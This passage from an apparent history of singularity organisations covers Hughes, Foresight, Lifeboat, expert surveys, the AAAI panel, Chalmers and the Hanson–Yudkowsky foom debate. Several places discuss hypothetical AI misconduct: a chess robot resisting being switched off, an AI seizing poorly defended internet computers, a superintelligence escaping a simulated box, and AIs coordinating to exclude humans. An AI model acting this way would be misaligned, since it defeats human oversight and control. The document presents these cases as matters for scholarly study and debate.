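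Hughes and Yudkowsky agreed that built-in rules like Asimov's would not make AI safe. Hughes expected such rules to work on a mind that learns and changes about as well as moral education works on people. But he relied on the outside controls that Yudkowsky had ruled out, which have to catch a dangerous system while people can still stop it. They would have a reasonable chance of doing so in a takeoff that lasted years, but in one that lasted days the agency might not have time to begin an inspection.

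Hughes's account of arms control is strong evidence against his plan. The biological weapons treaty had no inspectors, and in 2001 the United States rejected a proposal to add them, partly to protect commercial secrets. The United Nations could not force countries to cooperate with nuclear inspections. Hughes admitted that his agencies might sound as "quixotic" as Joy's proposed ban, but thought that people had no other choice.

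#### Four kinds of millennial thinking

Hughes was also a careful critic of the movement from within. He wrote the chapter *Millennial tendencies in responses to apocalyptic threats* (Hughes, 2008) for Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which also contains Yudkowsky's chapter on AI. He defined millennialism as the expectation that the world will be destroyed and replaced by a perfect one, when a redeemer comes to defeat the wicked and raise up the righteous. He found examples in Europe, India and China over several thousand years, and the same impulse in revolutionary socialism and fascism, whose followers thought they were relying on science or the state instead of prophecy.

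He argued that forecasts of technological catastrophe attract the same habits of thought, and that these lead people to misjudge both the size of a risk and what to do about it. Cannon (2008), in *James Hughes on Apocalypticism and Millennialism*, a Mormon transhumanist's summary of the chapter, lists four of them:

- **Utopian optimism:** expecting wonders and neglecting the risks.
- **Apocalyptic pessimism:** expecting destruction and neglecting the possibility of a good outcome.
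- **Fatalist passivity:** believing that the future is fixed, so that nothing people do will change it.
- **Exclusive messianism:** believing that one person or small group will save everybody.

Hughes's 2012 article has examples of each. He described Kurzweil as unusually optimistic about life after the singularity, while the computer scientist Hugo de Garis thought something like *Terminator* more likely. He found fatalism in the belief that no war, ban or energy crisis could change the course of technology. His messianic example was the Singularity Institute, whose attempt to build a Friendly AI that would protect humanity he called "a form of magical thinking".

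The institute gave Hughes some grounds for the charge, since it claimed to be the only organisation dedicated to the problem and hoped to finish before anyone careless did. But "magical" is unfair to a group that put technical work before good intentions. A better objection, which also suits Hughes's politics, is that a small private group would be choosing the goals of a machine that ruled everyone, with no voters or regulator to overrule it. Yudkowsky tried to answer this by proposing that the machine work out what humanity would want, but his group would still have decided how it did so.

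Fatalism describes the institute poorly, because its appeals for money made sense only if the outcome depended on what people did. In a Wikipedia passage that Hughes quoted, Singularitarians themselves listed uncertainty about the outcome and its dependence on human action as differences from religious prophecy. Kurzweil and Smart are better examples of fatalism, because both thought the main course of events was set.

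Hughes was not trying to discredit transhumanism. Geraci studied the movement as a scholar of religion, whereas Hughes had helped to run it and shared many of its hopes. He thought that millennial hopes and fears could motivate people to do useful work, provided that they checked their forecasts for the usual distortions. His list is a good start to such a check but can't complete it, because someone who predicts extinction out of a gloomy temperament may make exactly the same prediction as someone with good evidence.

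By 2012 Hughes was more worried about violence. Anarchist groups in Europe and Latin America had claimed responsibility for shooting a nuclear-engineering executive in Italy and trying to bomb nanotechnology laboratories in Mexico and Switzerland. Their manifesto named the Singularity Institute and Thiel among dozens of targets. Hughes was puzzled that so few Singularitarians who feared extinction had done more than give a little money to Friendly AI research. He attributed this partly to their inexperience with guns and their distance from one another. He did not mention the simpler explanation that they thought violence was wrong or would not stop research under way in many countries.

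### The Foresight Institute

Foresight became interested in AI through nanotechnology. Drexler had argued early on that AI systems could do engineering, which linked the two subjects because molecular machines would need an enormous amount of design work. Molecular manufacturing might also help AI by making computers smaller, cheaper and much more powerful.

Foresight's original goal had meanwhile become harder to promote. In a 2003 exchange with Drexler, the Nobel prize-winning chemist Richard Smalley argued that machines for assembling things molecule by molecule were physically impossible. Drexler disagreed, but most federal money for nanotechnology in the United States went to new materials and tiny devices. Foresight added "Nanotech" to its name in 2005 and dropped it in June 2009. It still gave annual prizes for nanotechnology, so the change at most reflected broader interests.

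By January 2010, the Foresight Institute's president was J. Storrs Hall, a computer scientist who had worked on nanotechnology and written a book about machine ethics. That month the institute held a conference in Palo Alto on how molecular manufacturing and AGI might advance each other. The conference made AGI one of Foresight's subjects, but the institute did not adopt a forecast or a position on how dangerous AGI would be.

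#### Hall on conscience and takeoff

Hall set out his position in his essay "Ethics for Machines" and his 2007 book *Beyond AI*. He thought that morality evolved because groups whose members cooperate do better than groups whose members cheat, and that intelligent machines that had to deal with other intelligent beings would have similar reasons to behave well. Their designers could also leave out some of the selfishness that natural selection gave people. Hall therefore thought that machines might become morally better than their makers, and that people had a duty to build such machines if they could.

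Cooperation is most beneficial when others can refuse to deal with a cheat. The chess robot cooperates with its owners while it is weak and resists once it is strong, without becoming any less moral. So Hall's argument is much stronger if many machines of similar ability develop together than if one machine gets far ahead of everyone.

He expected a soft takeoff, in which AI improves along with the rest of the economy. He argued that an AI as clever as one person that tried to improve itself alone would be like a single researcher competing with the whole scientific community. It would usually gain more by specialising in what it did well and buying better hardware and software from others.

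This is a good argument against a sudden leap by the first human-level machine. It is less convincing once such machines exist, because software is easy to copy. If 10,000 copies each worked ten times as fast as a person, they would do as much work as 100,000 researchers, and they could divide it among themselves without buying anything from outsiders. They would still need chips and experiments, which might slow them down.

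Foresight's official safety work was about nanotechnology. Its guidelines recommended that engineers make self-copying machines depend on special materials or limit how often they could copy themselves. Hughes welcomed such voluntary standards as a first step but did not think they would be enough. They are also a poor model for AI safety, because an intelligent machine that ran out of its special material might look for more, while a simple nanomachine would stop.

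### The Lifeboat Foundation

Lifeboat was the only one of the four to mention the singularity in its mission statement. Its founder, Eric Klien, and his colleagues described its purpose as encouraging science while helping people survive existential risks and the misuse of powerful technologies as humanity moved towards the singularity. The foundation did not define the singularity or argue that it was coming.

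The Lifeboat Foundation had more than a dozen programmes, including AsteroidShield, AIShield, BioShield for engineered diseases and NanoShield for nanomachines. Others covered hostile aliens, bunkers and the digital preservation of people's personalities. The foundation also thought that people should occasionally withhold dangerous knowledge, and it objected to the online publication of the 1918 influenza virus's genome. Kurzweil had taken the same view in a 2005 article with Joy, which Hughes called a rare point of agreement between the two.

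The amount of work behind each programme varied widely. NanoShield had a long technical paper by Vassar and the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas. Vassar mentioned their analysis when he introduced himself to the Singularity Institute's supporters as its new president, in a post on the blog now run by MIRI. AIShield had much less work behind it. It took up the Singularity Institute's concern about AI with harmful goals, but Lifeboat had no research team working on the problem and produced no method for solving it.

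The name also suggests the wrong kind of protection, because a superintelligence, unlike an asteroid, could study a defence and look for a way round it.

Lifeboat's advisory boards were much of what it had to show. Their hundreds of members included Kurzweil, Goertzel and Neil Jacobstein of Singularity University. Joining required very little of an adviser, so although the list is good evidence that many scientists and futurists were willing to be associated with the subject, it is a poor guide to how many were working on it.

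### Shared boards and speakers

The same few people appear repeatedly in the records of these organisations.

| Person | Roles |
|---|---|
| Nick Bostrom | Co-founder of the World Transhumanist Association and IEET, co-author of the declaration, director of the Future of Humanity Institute |
| Michael Vassar | President of the Singularity Institute, Humanity+ board member, speaker for IEET, participant in Foresight conferences, co-author of the NanoShield paper |
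| Ben Goertzel | Humanity+ board member, Singularity Institute director of research until 2010, adviser to Singularity University and Lifeboat |
| Sonia Arrison | Humanity+ board member, founder of Singularity University |
| Peter Diamandis | Co-founder of Singularity University, chair from 2004 of the committee for a Foresight nanotechnology prize |

These connections helped spread the Singularity Institute's vocabulary, though they could be loose. Vassar's talk for IEET, for example, was about the politics of willpower, not AI. Hughes, who ran IEET, had published his criticism of the Singularity Institute the year before Vassar became its president, but the two organisations kept dealing with each other's people. Outsiders who counted the groups discussing the singularity could easily have overestimated both how many people were involved and how much they agreed.

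## What academic and professional bodies said, 2005 to 2012

The advocates' lists of famous advisers were weak evidence that experts took the singularity seriously, and support from a university or professional society would have been stronger. Between 2005 and 2012, an Oxford institute, the main association of AI researchers and a journal of philosophy all took up the subject. The AI researchers were the most sceptical. The Oxford institute took the danger more seriously but was also much closer to the advocates.

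### AI among other catastrophes

Bostrom based his Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford's philosophy faculty. Catastrophic risk was one of the institute's four research programmes, according to the website for Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks*, and AI was one of many such risks.

People who came to Oxford to discuss pandemics or nuclear terrorism would also hear about superintelligence, so the argument about AI appeared alongside more respected subjects than it had at futurist conferences. Nuclear weapons already existed, but the case about superintelligence still rested on reasoning about machines that nobody had built.

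The institute launched the book at a conference in Oxford in July 2008, where Yudkowsky gave a talk called "Rationally Considering the End of the World". Bostrom and his colleague Anders Sandberg handed round an informal questionnaire. They asked for people's best guesses at the chance that various disasters would kill at least a million people, at least a billion, or everyone, before 2100. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, gave these medians, among others:

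| Cause of death | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Weapons made with molecular nanotechnology | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| All wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Largest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Largest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |

The median for extinction from any cause was 19%. AI is the only danger with the same figure for killing a billion people as for extinction. A natural pandemic that kills a billion people leaves survivors, but the respondents apparently thought that an AI able to kill that many would probably kill everyone. That fits the Singularity Institute's claim that nobody would get a second attempt.

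The figures deserve little weight. People who attend a conference on global catastrophes probably worry about them more than most, and Sandberg and Bostrom did not say how many answered. They also left out blank answers, though they suspected that some people had left a blank to mean zero. If a third of the participants skipped the AI question because they thought the chance was zero, the true median would be the 25th percentile of the answers given.

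The participants agreed even less about what to do. Some advised governments not to fund AI, nanotechnology and cognitive enhancement, while others wanted crash programmes to make sure the right people got these technologies first.

### Two polls about dates

In March 2009 Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel questioned 21 people at the second AGI conference, in Washington DC. Eleven were academics, including six PhD students. Most of the others worked for companies or independent research groups, and one was a patent attorney. All but four did AI research (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010, *How Long Till Human-Level AI?*, *h+ Magazine*).

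The participants estimated when AI would pass a Turing test, do the schoolwork of a third-grader (a child of eight or nine), produce science worthy of a Nobel prize and become superhuman. They answered again assuming that AGI research received $100 billion a year. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* notes that a typing error turned this into $1 billion on some forms, but that the assumed funding changed the predictions by only a few years either way. Many participants thought AGI depended on theoretical breakthroughs by a few capable people, which was also roughly the Singularity Institute's view.

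Baum and the Goertzels asked for the probability of an outcome bad for humanity if the first AGI to pass the Turing test came from an open-source project, the US military or a private company. Four of the 21 respondents put the probability above 60% in all three cases. The others disagreed widely, and most thought the risk depended on who built the machine. Some feared the AI itself and others feared the people who would control it.

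The Future of Humanity Institute ran a similar poll at its Winter Intelligence conference in January 2011, which brought together philosophers, cognitive scientists and AI researchers. *Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011) reports 35 responses, a response rate of about 41%. The survey defined human-level machine intelligence as a machine that can substitute for people in virtually all cognitive tasks, including those that need scientific creativity, common sense or social skills. Respondents gave the years by which they thought such a machine would be 10%, 50% and 90% likely to exist, assuming that no global catastrophe stopped progress.

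| Median year for | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing a Turing test (AGI conference, 2009) | 2020 | 2040 | 2075 |
| Nobel-quality science (AGI conference, 2009) | 2020 | 2045 | 2100 |
| Human-level machine intelligence (Oxford, 2011) | 2028 | 2050 | 2150 |

Individual estimates varied widely around the medians. At Oxford, the dates given for an even chance ranged from 2030 to 3050, and two people thought it would never happen.

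The Oxford participants also divided their probability among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad, and put most of it on the two extremes. Sandberg and Bostrom found that many individuals gave strong weight to both, so the result did not simply reflect a split between optimists and pessimists. These participants expected AI to have enormous effects but were unsure whether they would be good or bad.

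#### Who answered

Both polls surveyed people who had chosen to attend a conference on machine intelligence. Sandberg and Bostrom warned that their respondents were an "already self-selected group" and that some had come with others who probably thought as they did. The average respondent reported having done close to sustained study of the subject before arriving.

In 2006 the organisers of AI@50, a conference for the field's fiftieth anniversary, asked a handpicked group of academic AI researchers when computers would simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Most of the group did not work on AGI. In response, 41% answered "more than 50 years" and another 41% answered "never".

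Goertzel and colleagues also reported this result, but thought it broadly agreed with their own. They concluded that human-level AI "just around the corner" was no longer a fringe belief. That is fair if it means only that many informed people held it. But about four in five of the AI@50 group put human-level AI beyond 2056 or ruled it out, so it was still a minority view among ordinary AI researchers. The journal version, *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011), concluded more cautiously that people should seriously consider the possibility.

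Much larger polls later produced similar dates. In one from 2023, listed by AI Impacts, 1,714 AI researchers gave medians of 2027, 2047 and 2186, close to those of the 35 people at Oxford. But only 15% of those invited replied, and a similar poll a year earlier gave 2060 rather than 2047 for the 50% chance, so some of the agreement is probably luck.

Sandberg and Bostrom asked whether IBM's computer Watson would beat two champions of the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in a match due within weeks. The median respondent gave it a 64.5% chance, and it won. A single result is very little evidence of how well the same people could foresee 2050.

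### The AI researchers' panel

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) is the field's main professional society. In 2008 its president, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research, set up a panel on the long-term future of AI and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI asked the panel to examine the "myths and potential realities" behind people's anxieties about AI, and to consider whether the field needed guidelines for research or policies to constrain autonomous systems.

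AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 members including the chairs, among them Andrew Ng, Sebastian Thrun, Tom Mitchell and Margaret Boden. None came from the Singularity Institute. After months of discussion by email and phone, most members met on 21 and 22 February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had discussed the dangers of gene splicing in 1975.

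The chairs liked the association with responsible science but did not want to overstate it. Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, explained that the biologists had met during a moratorium because their field had suddenly gained a new power, whereas AI had progressed gracefully, at a pace many of its own scientists found disappointing.

#### What the panel concluded

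Horvitz and Selman reported "overall skepticism" on the panel about an intelligence explosion, a "coming singularity" and a large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems. One of the panel's three groups considered these fears and suggested telling the public that radical outcomes were unlikely and explaining why scientists felt comfortable.

In the same pages, the members came closer to what the advocates wanted. They broadly agreed that research on understanding and verifying the full range of a complex system's behaviour would be valuable. Some also wanted researchers to properly define the different versions of an "intelligence explosion" and study how likely each was.

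A second group focused on nearer-term problems. It wanted AI that protected people's privacy, explained its reasoning and uncertainty, and passed control smoothly to and from a human. It also worried that criminals or hostile governments would build malware that could learn, study a person over a long period and then secretly act against them. The chairs knew of no such malware yet, and recommended working on defences before it appeared. The remaining group discussed who is liable when an autonomous system causes unforeseen harm, especially in medicine or the targeting of weapons, and how machines that imitate feelings affect the people who interact with them.

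This is a sensible list, and the work on verification and explanation would be useful whether or not an intelligence explosion ever came. The argument against an explosion is much weaker, because Horvitz and Selman stated the panel's scepticism but gave almost no reasons for it. The closest thing to a reason is the field's slow progress, and Yudkowsky compared AI with the first reactor to show why slow progress might not predict what would happen next. Nobody had shown that AI resembled a reactor, so the panel could reasonably have asked the advocates for evidence, but it published no such exchange.

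Horvitz and Selman's description of the debate also left out the most serious version of the worry. They put Kurzweil at the utopian end and novels and films about rebellious robots at the catastrophic end. Omohundro's chess robot, which resists being switched off without any rebellious feelings, fits neither end. They did say that the panel reviewed earlier writing on the intelligence explosion, so some members may well have known his argument.

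Not every member was sceptical. David McAllester, who ran a computer science institute in Chicago, told a blogger that computers would definitely outthink people eventually and might do so within a couple of decades, according to Computational Complexity's *The Singularity* (2009).

#### How each side used it

The public mostly heard about the panel from the front page of the New York Times that July. In *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009), John Markoff wrote that researchers were debating whether to limit work that might lead to a loss of human control. The headline suggested the opposite of the panel's conclusion. A few paragraphs into the article, Markoff reported that the researchers generally discounted both a highly centralised superintelligence and the idea, raised by Hughes, that a mind might arise spontaneously from the internet.

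Horvitz used the publicity to make the sceptical case, comparing the technologists' visions to the Rapture, the Christian belief that the faithful will be carried up to heaven. The panel's scepticism was also a reason to shift attention to what it called "actionable, shorter-term challenges". Horvitz later traced the *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, which he founded, back to this panel.

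Supporters of the Singularity Institute were slow to notice the interim report, and when they did, they complained that the panel had published nothing to justify its position. Asked online about AI experts who disagreed with him, Yudkowsky said he would take notice if critics drew a different feedback cycle from his and showed that it fitted the historical evidence equally well. This is a reasonable demand, though it puts the burden on people who had never claimed that there was an intelligence explosion to explain. The panel could have settled some of this dispute in its final report, but it had still not issued one in 2012.

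### Chalmers puts the argument in order

David Chalmers, one of the best-known philosophers of mind, analysed the argument step by step, which the panel had not done. He had been interested in these ideas since he was a student and had heard the word "singularity" in 1997. He says in a note in *The Singularity* (Chalmers 2010) that an invitation to speak at the 2009 Singularity Summit spurred him to think further. The Summit's influence is clearer in his case than in Omohundro's. He also thanked Vassar and Shulman for comments and referred readers to *Creating Friendly AI* for a fuller treatment of how to constrain an AI's values.

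He used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the cleverest person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument then has three premises:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

He chose cautious time frames, with "before long" meaning within centuries and "soon after" meaning within decades. Each premise also includes the condition "absent defeaters", where defeaters are disasters, a lack of interest in building such machines, or a successful effort to stop people building them.

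For the first premise, Chalmers argued that the brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to emulate one. He also argued that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to do it faster. For the next premise, he argued that most ways of making AI can be improved to produce more intelligent AI. A better learning algorithm, for example, yields a better learner. Brain emulation is an exception, because a more exact copy of a brain is no more intelligent. Human reproduction has the same limit, because improving the process does not lead to more intelligent children.

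The last premise depends on what he called the proportionality thesis, the claim that a gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation is 10% more intelligent than the one before, the 49th is over 100 times as intelligent as the people who started the process. If the gains halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the total gain never exceeds about 21%.

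Chalmers accepted that this was the most serious structural objection, but thought the thesis was plausible. He argued that small differences between people seem to make large differences to what they design, and contrasted Turing, who gave us the computer, with an average person, who designs nothing of importance. The example is not very strong, because Turing had a century of mathematics to build on, and we remember him because he succeeded, while many people of similar ability did not.

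His answer to people who doubt that intelligence is one measurable thing is better. The argument needs only some ability that improves itself, such as programming, and a link between that ability and others that matter. A critic then has to argue that no ability improves itself, that the one that does has little effect on anything else, or that something stops people and machines from using it. Separating these objections is the paper's main contribution, because the AAAI panel's "overall skepticism" could have meant any of them.

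Chalmers thought the most likely obstacle was that people or machines might choose not to continue developing more capable AI, but he was not confident that they would make that choice. He discussed this with cadets and staff at the US military academy at West Point, who agreed that the government would not try to prevent AI+, since a foreign power might then build it first.

#### Where he agreed with the Singularity Institute

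Chalmers put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at better than even but said he would be surprised to see it within three decades. He also discussed the institute's central fear in a philosophy journal, writing that a powerful machine that valued science and was merely neutral about human beings would be enough to make human survival unlikely in the long run.

Chalmers connected this with an old dispute in philosophy. David Hume held that reason does not fix a person's goals, so a mind of any intelligence could have any goal. Immanuel Kant held that a fully rational being would be moral. If Kant was right and intelligence brings rationality, an intelligence explosion might also bring a moral explosion. Yudkowsky had started with a view like Kant's but had abandoned it by 2004. Chalmers leaned towards Hume but was not certain.

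His practical advice differed from the institute's. He thought it was optimistic to expect the first AI+ to have provably benign goals, and preferred to start with emulated or enhanced human brains, because we at least understand their values. Failing that, he wanted developers to build AI inside a simulated world and study it there before letting it out. He conceded that this "leakproof" world would not hold a superintelligence, which could talk its way out, as Vinge had said. But he thought it might hold the earlier, weaker systems, the ones developers would have a chance to correct.

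Chalmers wrote that academics had largely ignored the singularity, perhaps because the idea seemed so speculative. His reputation helped to change that. The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* published responses across two issues, and Chalmers (2012) replied to 26 contributions in *The singularity*. Philosophers could now debate an intelligence explosion by disputing a numbered premise, without having to defend the Singularity Institute or read its work.

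### Advocates and critics in one book

*Singularity Hypotheses* (2012), a collection in a Springer series for scholarly readers, gave the institute's writers a similar opportunity. The four editors, Eden, Moor, Søraker and Steinhart, printed short replies after the chapters, so that advocates and critics appeared together. In a chapter near the front, Muehlhauser and Salamon suggested that human-level AI might arrive this century and lead fairly quickly to systems far more capable than humanity as a whole. Chalmers had set a lower bar, comparing his superintelligence with the cleverest single person.

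The editors also reprinted the AAAI panel's interim report, with responses from Vinge and the AI researcher Itamar Arel. Arel thought the panel was cautious because researchers, disappointed that the long-awaited breakthrough had not come, had settled for a narrow idea of what AI was. He thought a breakthrough might come fairly soon, pointed to deep learning as a promising approach inspired by the brain, and warned that dismissing the more dramatic scenarios could prove a mistake of "epic proportions".

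Inclusion in the book did not show that a chapter was right, and people who contribute to a book about the singularity, like the Oxford respondents, mostly find the subject interesting already. But a sceptical student could now find the institute's case in a university library, with an objection printed after it.

Vinge's response was more surprising, since in 1993 he had thought the singularity might bring human extinction. He agreed with the panel that AI research was only part of a much larger human undertaking, and thought the most important way to secure a good outcome was to give people better tools for working together. He wrote that nobody needed to "cry in the wilderness" about the singularity, as people had about climate change, because more and more people would join in, "mostly for happy reasons". The Singularity Institute would have agreed that more people would join in, but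 was worried that they would do so for happy reasons.

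## The arguments between the organisations, 2008 to 2012

By 2012 the organisations that talked about the singularity had taken very different positions on the four questions that divided them.

| Organisation | What is the singularity? | How likely, and when? | Will it go well by default? | Hasten, steer or delay it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singularity Institute | An intelligence explosion | Quite likely this century, but no date | No, it will probably kill everyone | Steer it by making AI safe before anyone builds AGI |
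| Singularity University | A catch-all name for fast-growing technologies | The growth has already begun | Mostly, if leaders learn to use the technology | Hasten the useful applications |
| Humanity+ | A conjecture on which members disagree | No official view | It could be wonderful or terrible | Speed up good uses and reduce risks |
| IEET | No official definition | No official view | Only with good policy | Steer it through regulation and fair access |
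| Foresight Institute | No official definition | No official view | Probably, if designers take care | Hasten nanotechnology, with safeguards |
| Lifeboat Foundation | Something humanity is moving towards | Coming, but no date | Not without defences | Build the defences first |
| Future of Humanity Institute | One of several possible catastrophes | No official view | Very uncertain | Study the risks |
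| AAAI panel | An intelligence explosion that members doubted | Unlikely | Radical outcomes are unlikely either way | Work on nearer-term problems |

Most of these organisations never argued with one another at length. The long public disputes were about the Singularity Institute, which made the boldest claims, and its main opponents already took the subject seriously. The economist Robin Hanson shared a blog with Yudkowsky, Ben Goertzel had been the institute's director of research, and Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, was deciding what to tell donors about the institute.

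### One project or the whole economy?

Hanson had criticised a draft of Yudkowsky's chapter on AI risk in June 2006. He thought Yudkowsky's conclusion that an isolated AI would probably improve very fast relied on unexplained intuitions. They argued about it at length on Overcoming Bias in 2008, mostly in November and December. The institute later reprinted the posts as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" was their word for an AI's sudden climb to superintelligence.

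Both men expected machines to transform the world. Hanson thought the first humanlike machines would probably be emulations, meaning computer copies of scanned human brains, and that the economy would then grow far faster than it ever had. They disagreed about whether a single project could get far enough ahead of everyone else to take over the world.

#### Hanson's case

Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool, which makes tools for improving tools. It keeps its best inventions to itself and uses each one to develop the next, until its costs are so low that it can dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that this could work.

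The closest real example Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that people use computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals. But the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up, and its tools never made it radically more productive, even at improving tools. Hanson argued that a few key insights are not enough, because most tools also need thousands of small improvements, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

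Engelbart's story is a good warning about clever teams with a head start. It is less relevant to AI, because his tools still depended on people to do the thinking, and those people did not get any cleverer. Yudkowsky thought this was why Engelbart's team failed to take over while human brains succeeded.

Hanson also had a historical argument, which he restated after the debate in *Foom Debate, Again* (Hanson, 2013). He counted only three occasions in the last few million years when humanity's overall capacity suddenly began to grow much faster and kept doing so: the arrival of humans, farming and industry. Dozens of other factors had come and gone without this effect. The gains had also spread more equally each time, and he thought all three jumps came mainly from better ways to share innovations. He concluded that AIs' ability to redesign themselves would be a new factor, but that one new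 factor was unlikely to cause a foom.

Three events are a very small sample, and Hanson called his conclusion a weak prior, meaning a starting estimate that better evidence could overturn. His point about sharing is stronger. Suppose a project starts with a millionth of the world's capacity for AI research and doubles its capacity every month, while everybody else doubles theirs every year. The project overtakes the rest of the world in about 22 months. But if its competitors can copy each improvement as it appears, they also double every month, and the project's share stays at a millionth. So a fast-growing project could take control of the world only if it also kept its methods secret or used them in a way that others couldn't.

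#### Yudkowsky's case

Yudkowsky thought farming and industry were the wrong comparison, because the human brain had stayed roughly the same throughout. People used their brains to build up knowledge, but they couldn't use that knowledge to redesign the brain, which evolution had built. He compared this to owning a bond and spending the interest. A $100 bond that pays $10 a year yields $300 over thirty years. If the owner reinvests the interest at the same rate, the $100 grows to about $1,745. An AI that could rewrite its own code would be like the owner who reinvests, because it could use its research to improve the mind doing the research.

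He did not think anybody could use an equation like this to predict what an AI would do, but he expected one of two extremes. The improvements might run out quickly. A compiler, which translates programs into code a machine can run, can rewrite itself to run faster, but it gains perhaps 50% and then stops. Lenat's Eurisko also improved some of its own rules before its progress stalled. Or each improvement might lead to further ones, and the AI's abilities would increase very rapidly. He thought a steady climb would need exactly the right rate of diminishing returns, which he called a narrow "keyhole".

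Hanson replied that growth usually involves dozens of factors that affect one another and together normally produce a steady exponential. This is a serious problem for the keyhole argument. Economies have reinvested their output for centuries without collapsing or exploding, partly because the scarcest input limits growth. A factory with ten times as many machines but the same supply of steel does not make ten times as many cars. Yudkowsky needed a reason to think that a similar shortage, such as of chips or time to run experiments, would not limit an AI.

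Part of his reason was hardware. He imagined an AI whose planned improvements would take another fifty years. It then takes over badly defended computers on the internet, or rents more, and gets 10,000 times as much computing power. Even if this makes it only ten times faster, fifty years becomes five, and it can apply every later improvement on the larger scale. The example is a good answer to the assumption that a slow start means a slow finish, but it depends on the world having a great deal of spare, unprotected computing power that suits the AI.

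The other part came from evolution. Human brains are about three times as large as one would expect for a primate of our size, and our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees only about five million years ago. Yudkowsky inferred that improving brains had not become much harder on the way to human intelligence, even for a process as unintelligent as natural selection. Hanson said he had yet to understand this argument. The argument suggests that nothing blocks progress just below the human level, but it is much weaker evidence about progress above that level. Most of the difference between a modern city and a troop of chimpanzees also arose after human brains had stopped changing much, as people accumulated and shared knowledge, which was the kind of growth Hanson had in mind.

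#### What kind of thing is a mind?

This led to their deepest disagreement. Hanson thought that a mind consists mostly of content, a huge store of useful knowledge and skills that takes a long time to build. He admired Cyc, Lenat's later project to enter common-sense facts into a computer by hand. Yudkowsky thought that intelligence depends mostly on architecture, or the way a system learns, and that a good architecture could pick up the content quickly. He said that even a Moon-sized computer running Cyc would not frighten him.

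If Hanson was right, an isolated project would have to recreate most of what the world knew, and trading with others would be much quicker. Yudkowsky's view implied that a small team with a few deep insights might need little from anybody else. Nobody had a working AI that could settle the disagreement.

They also disagreed about how to reason about something unprecedented. Hanson wanted to use ideas that economists had already tested on real cases of growth, because people can easily invent a new theory that fits a distant event. Yudkowsky asked how anybody could have predicted the effect of human intelligence using only ideas tested before humans existed. Hanson admitted that some hypothetical observers might not have had enough evidence to predict it reasonably well. That weakens his rule but does not make Yudkowsky's theory any more likely to be true, because when familiar ideas fail,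 most of the unfamiliar ones that replace them are wrong too.

#### How fast, and does it matter?

Hanson summed up Yudkowsky's view as holding that an AI would go from unimportant to taking over the world in about a week. He estimated this at around sixty doublings of its capability, or one roughly every three hours. He thought almost no AI researcher or growth economist would accept such a rate.

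Yudkowsky said this did not sound right. He said people might spend years pushing an AI up to the critical point, after which it would improve by a factor of between a hundred and a million before it developed nanotechnology, and grow further after that. He added that his core argument did not require a takeoff within a week, and that one lasting two years would be enough. Hanson pointed out that if people noticed such an AI after one year, they might have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a project secure for two years would be difficult but hardly unheard of.

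The two-year version is much more plausible than the weekend version that Hanson often attacked. It also depends much more on what other people do in that time, which is a subject economists and historians know better than the design of minds.

Hanson also had a moral objection. Yudkowsky wanted a Friendly AI to act on what humanity as a whole would want, and thought this was fair to everyone. Hanson replied that many people would still see an attempt to give such an AI control of the world as an act of war against them. But the future Hanson expected was not obviously safe either. In it, AIs compete and trade within a shared legal system, while unproductive humans live on a tiny share of enormous wealth because the law still protects their property. Yudkowsky doubted that the AIs would go on enforcing those laws. He feared that they "would have no trouble coordinating to cut the legacy humans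 out", so even a takeoff spread across the whole economy might end badly for people. Hanson expected AIs to have their own reasons for keeping property rights stable, but he did not guarantee that they would.

In a 2013 Econlib post about the free e-book of the debate, an economist agreed with Hanson that any superintelligence would arrive gradually, but was surprised that Hanson found superintelligence plausible at all.

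### Yudkowsky's restatement in 2013

By 2013 Yudkowsky wanted a way to argue about takeoff without exchanging historical comparisons. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) examines how large the returns are on "cognitive reinvestment", in which an AI uses its thinking to get more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms, which then produce more thinking. He again used the reactor's *k* as a loose measure of how much each round yields, and described three cases.

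| Scenario | Returns | Main argument | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fizzle | *k* below 1 | Many problems need exponentially more computing for each further gain, and the easy discoveries go first | AIs cost more than they are worth and life continues much as before |
| Combustion | *k* slightly above 1 | The world economy already reinvests its discoveries and grows steadily, and no single AI matters much beside it | Growth speeds up gradually until the economy doubles every month to a year |
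| Explosion | *k* well above 1, with quick returns | Evolution improved brains without rising costs, and people have never been able to reinvest in their own brains | One AI improves rapidly and develops new technology before others can respond |

As an example of a fizzle, suppose a million units of thinking raise an AI's ability by the base-10 logarithm of a million, which is 6. If the AI then reinvests those 6 units as well, its total gain is the logarithm of 1,000,006, or about 6.000003, so reinvesting adds almost nothing.

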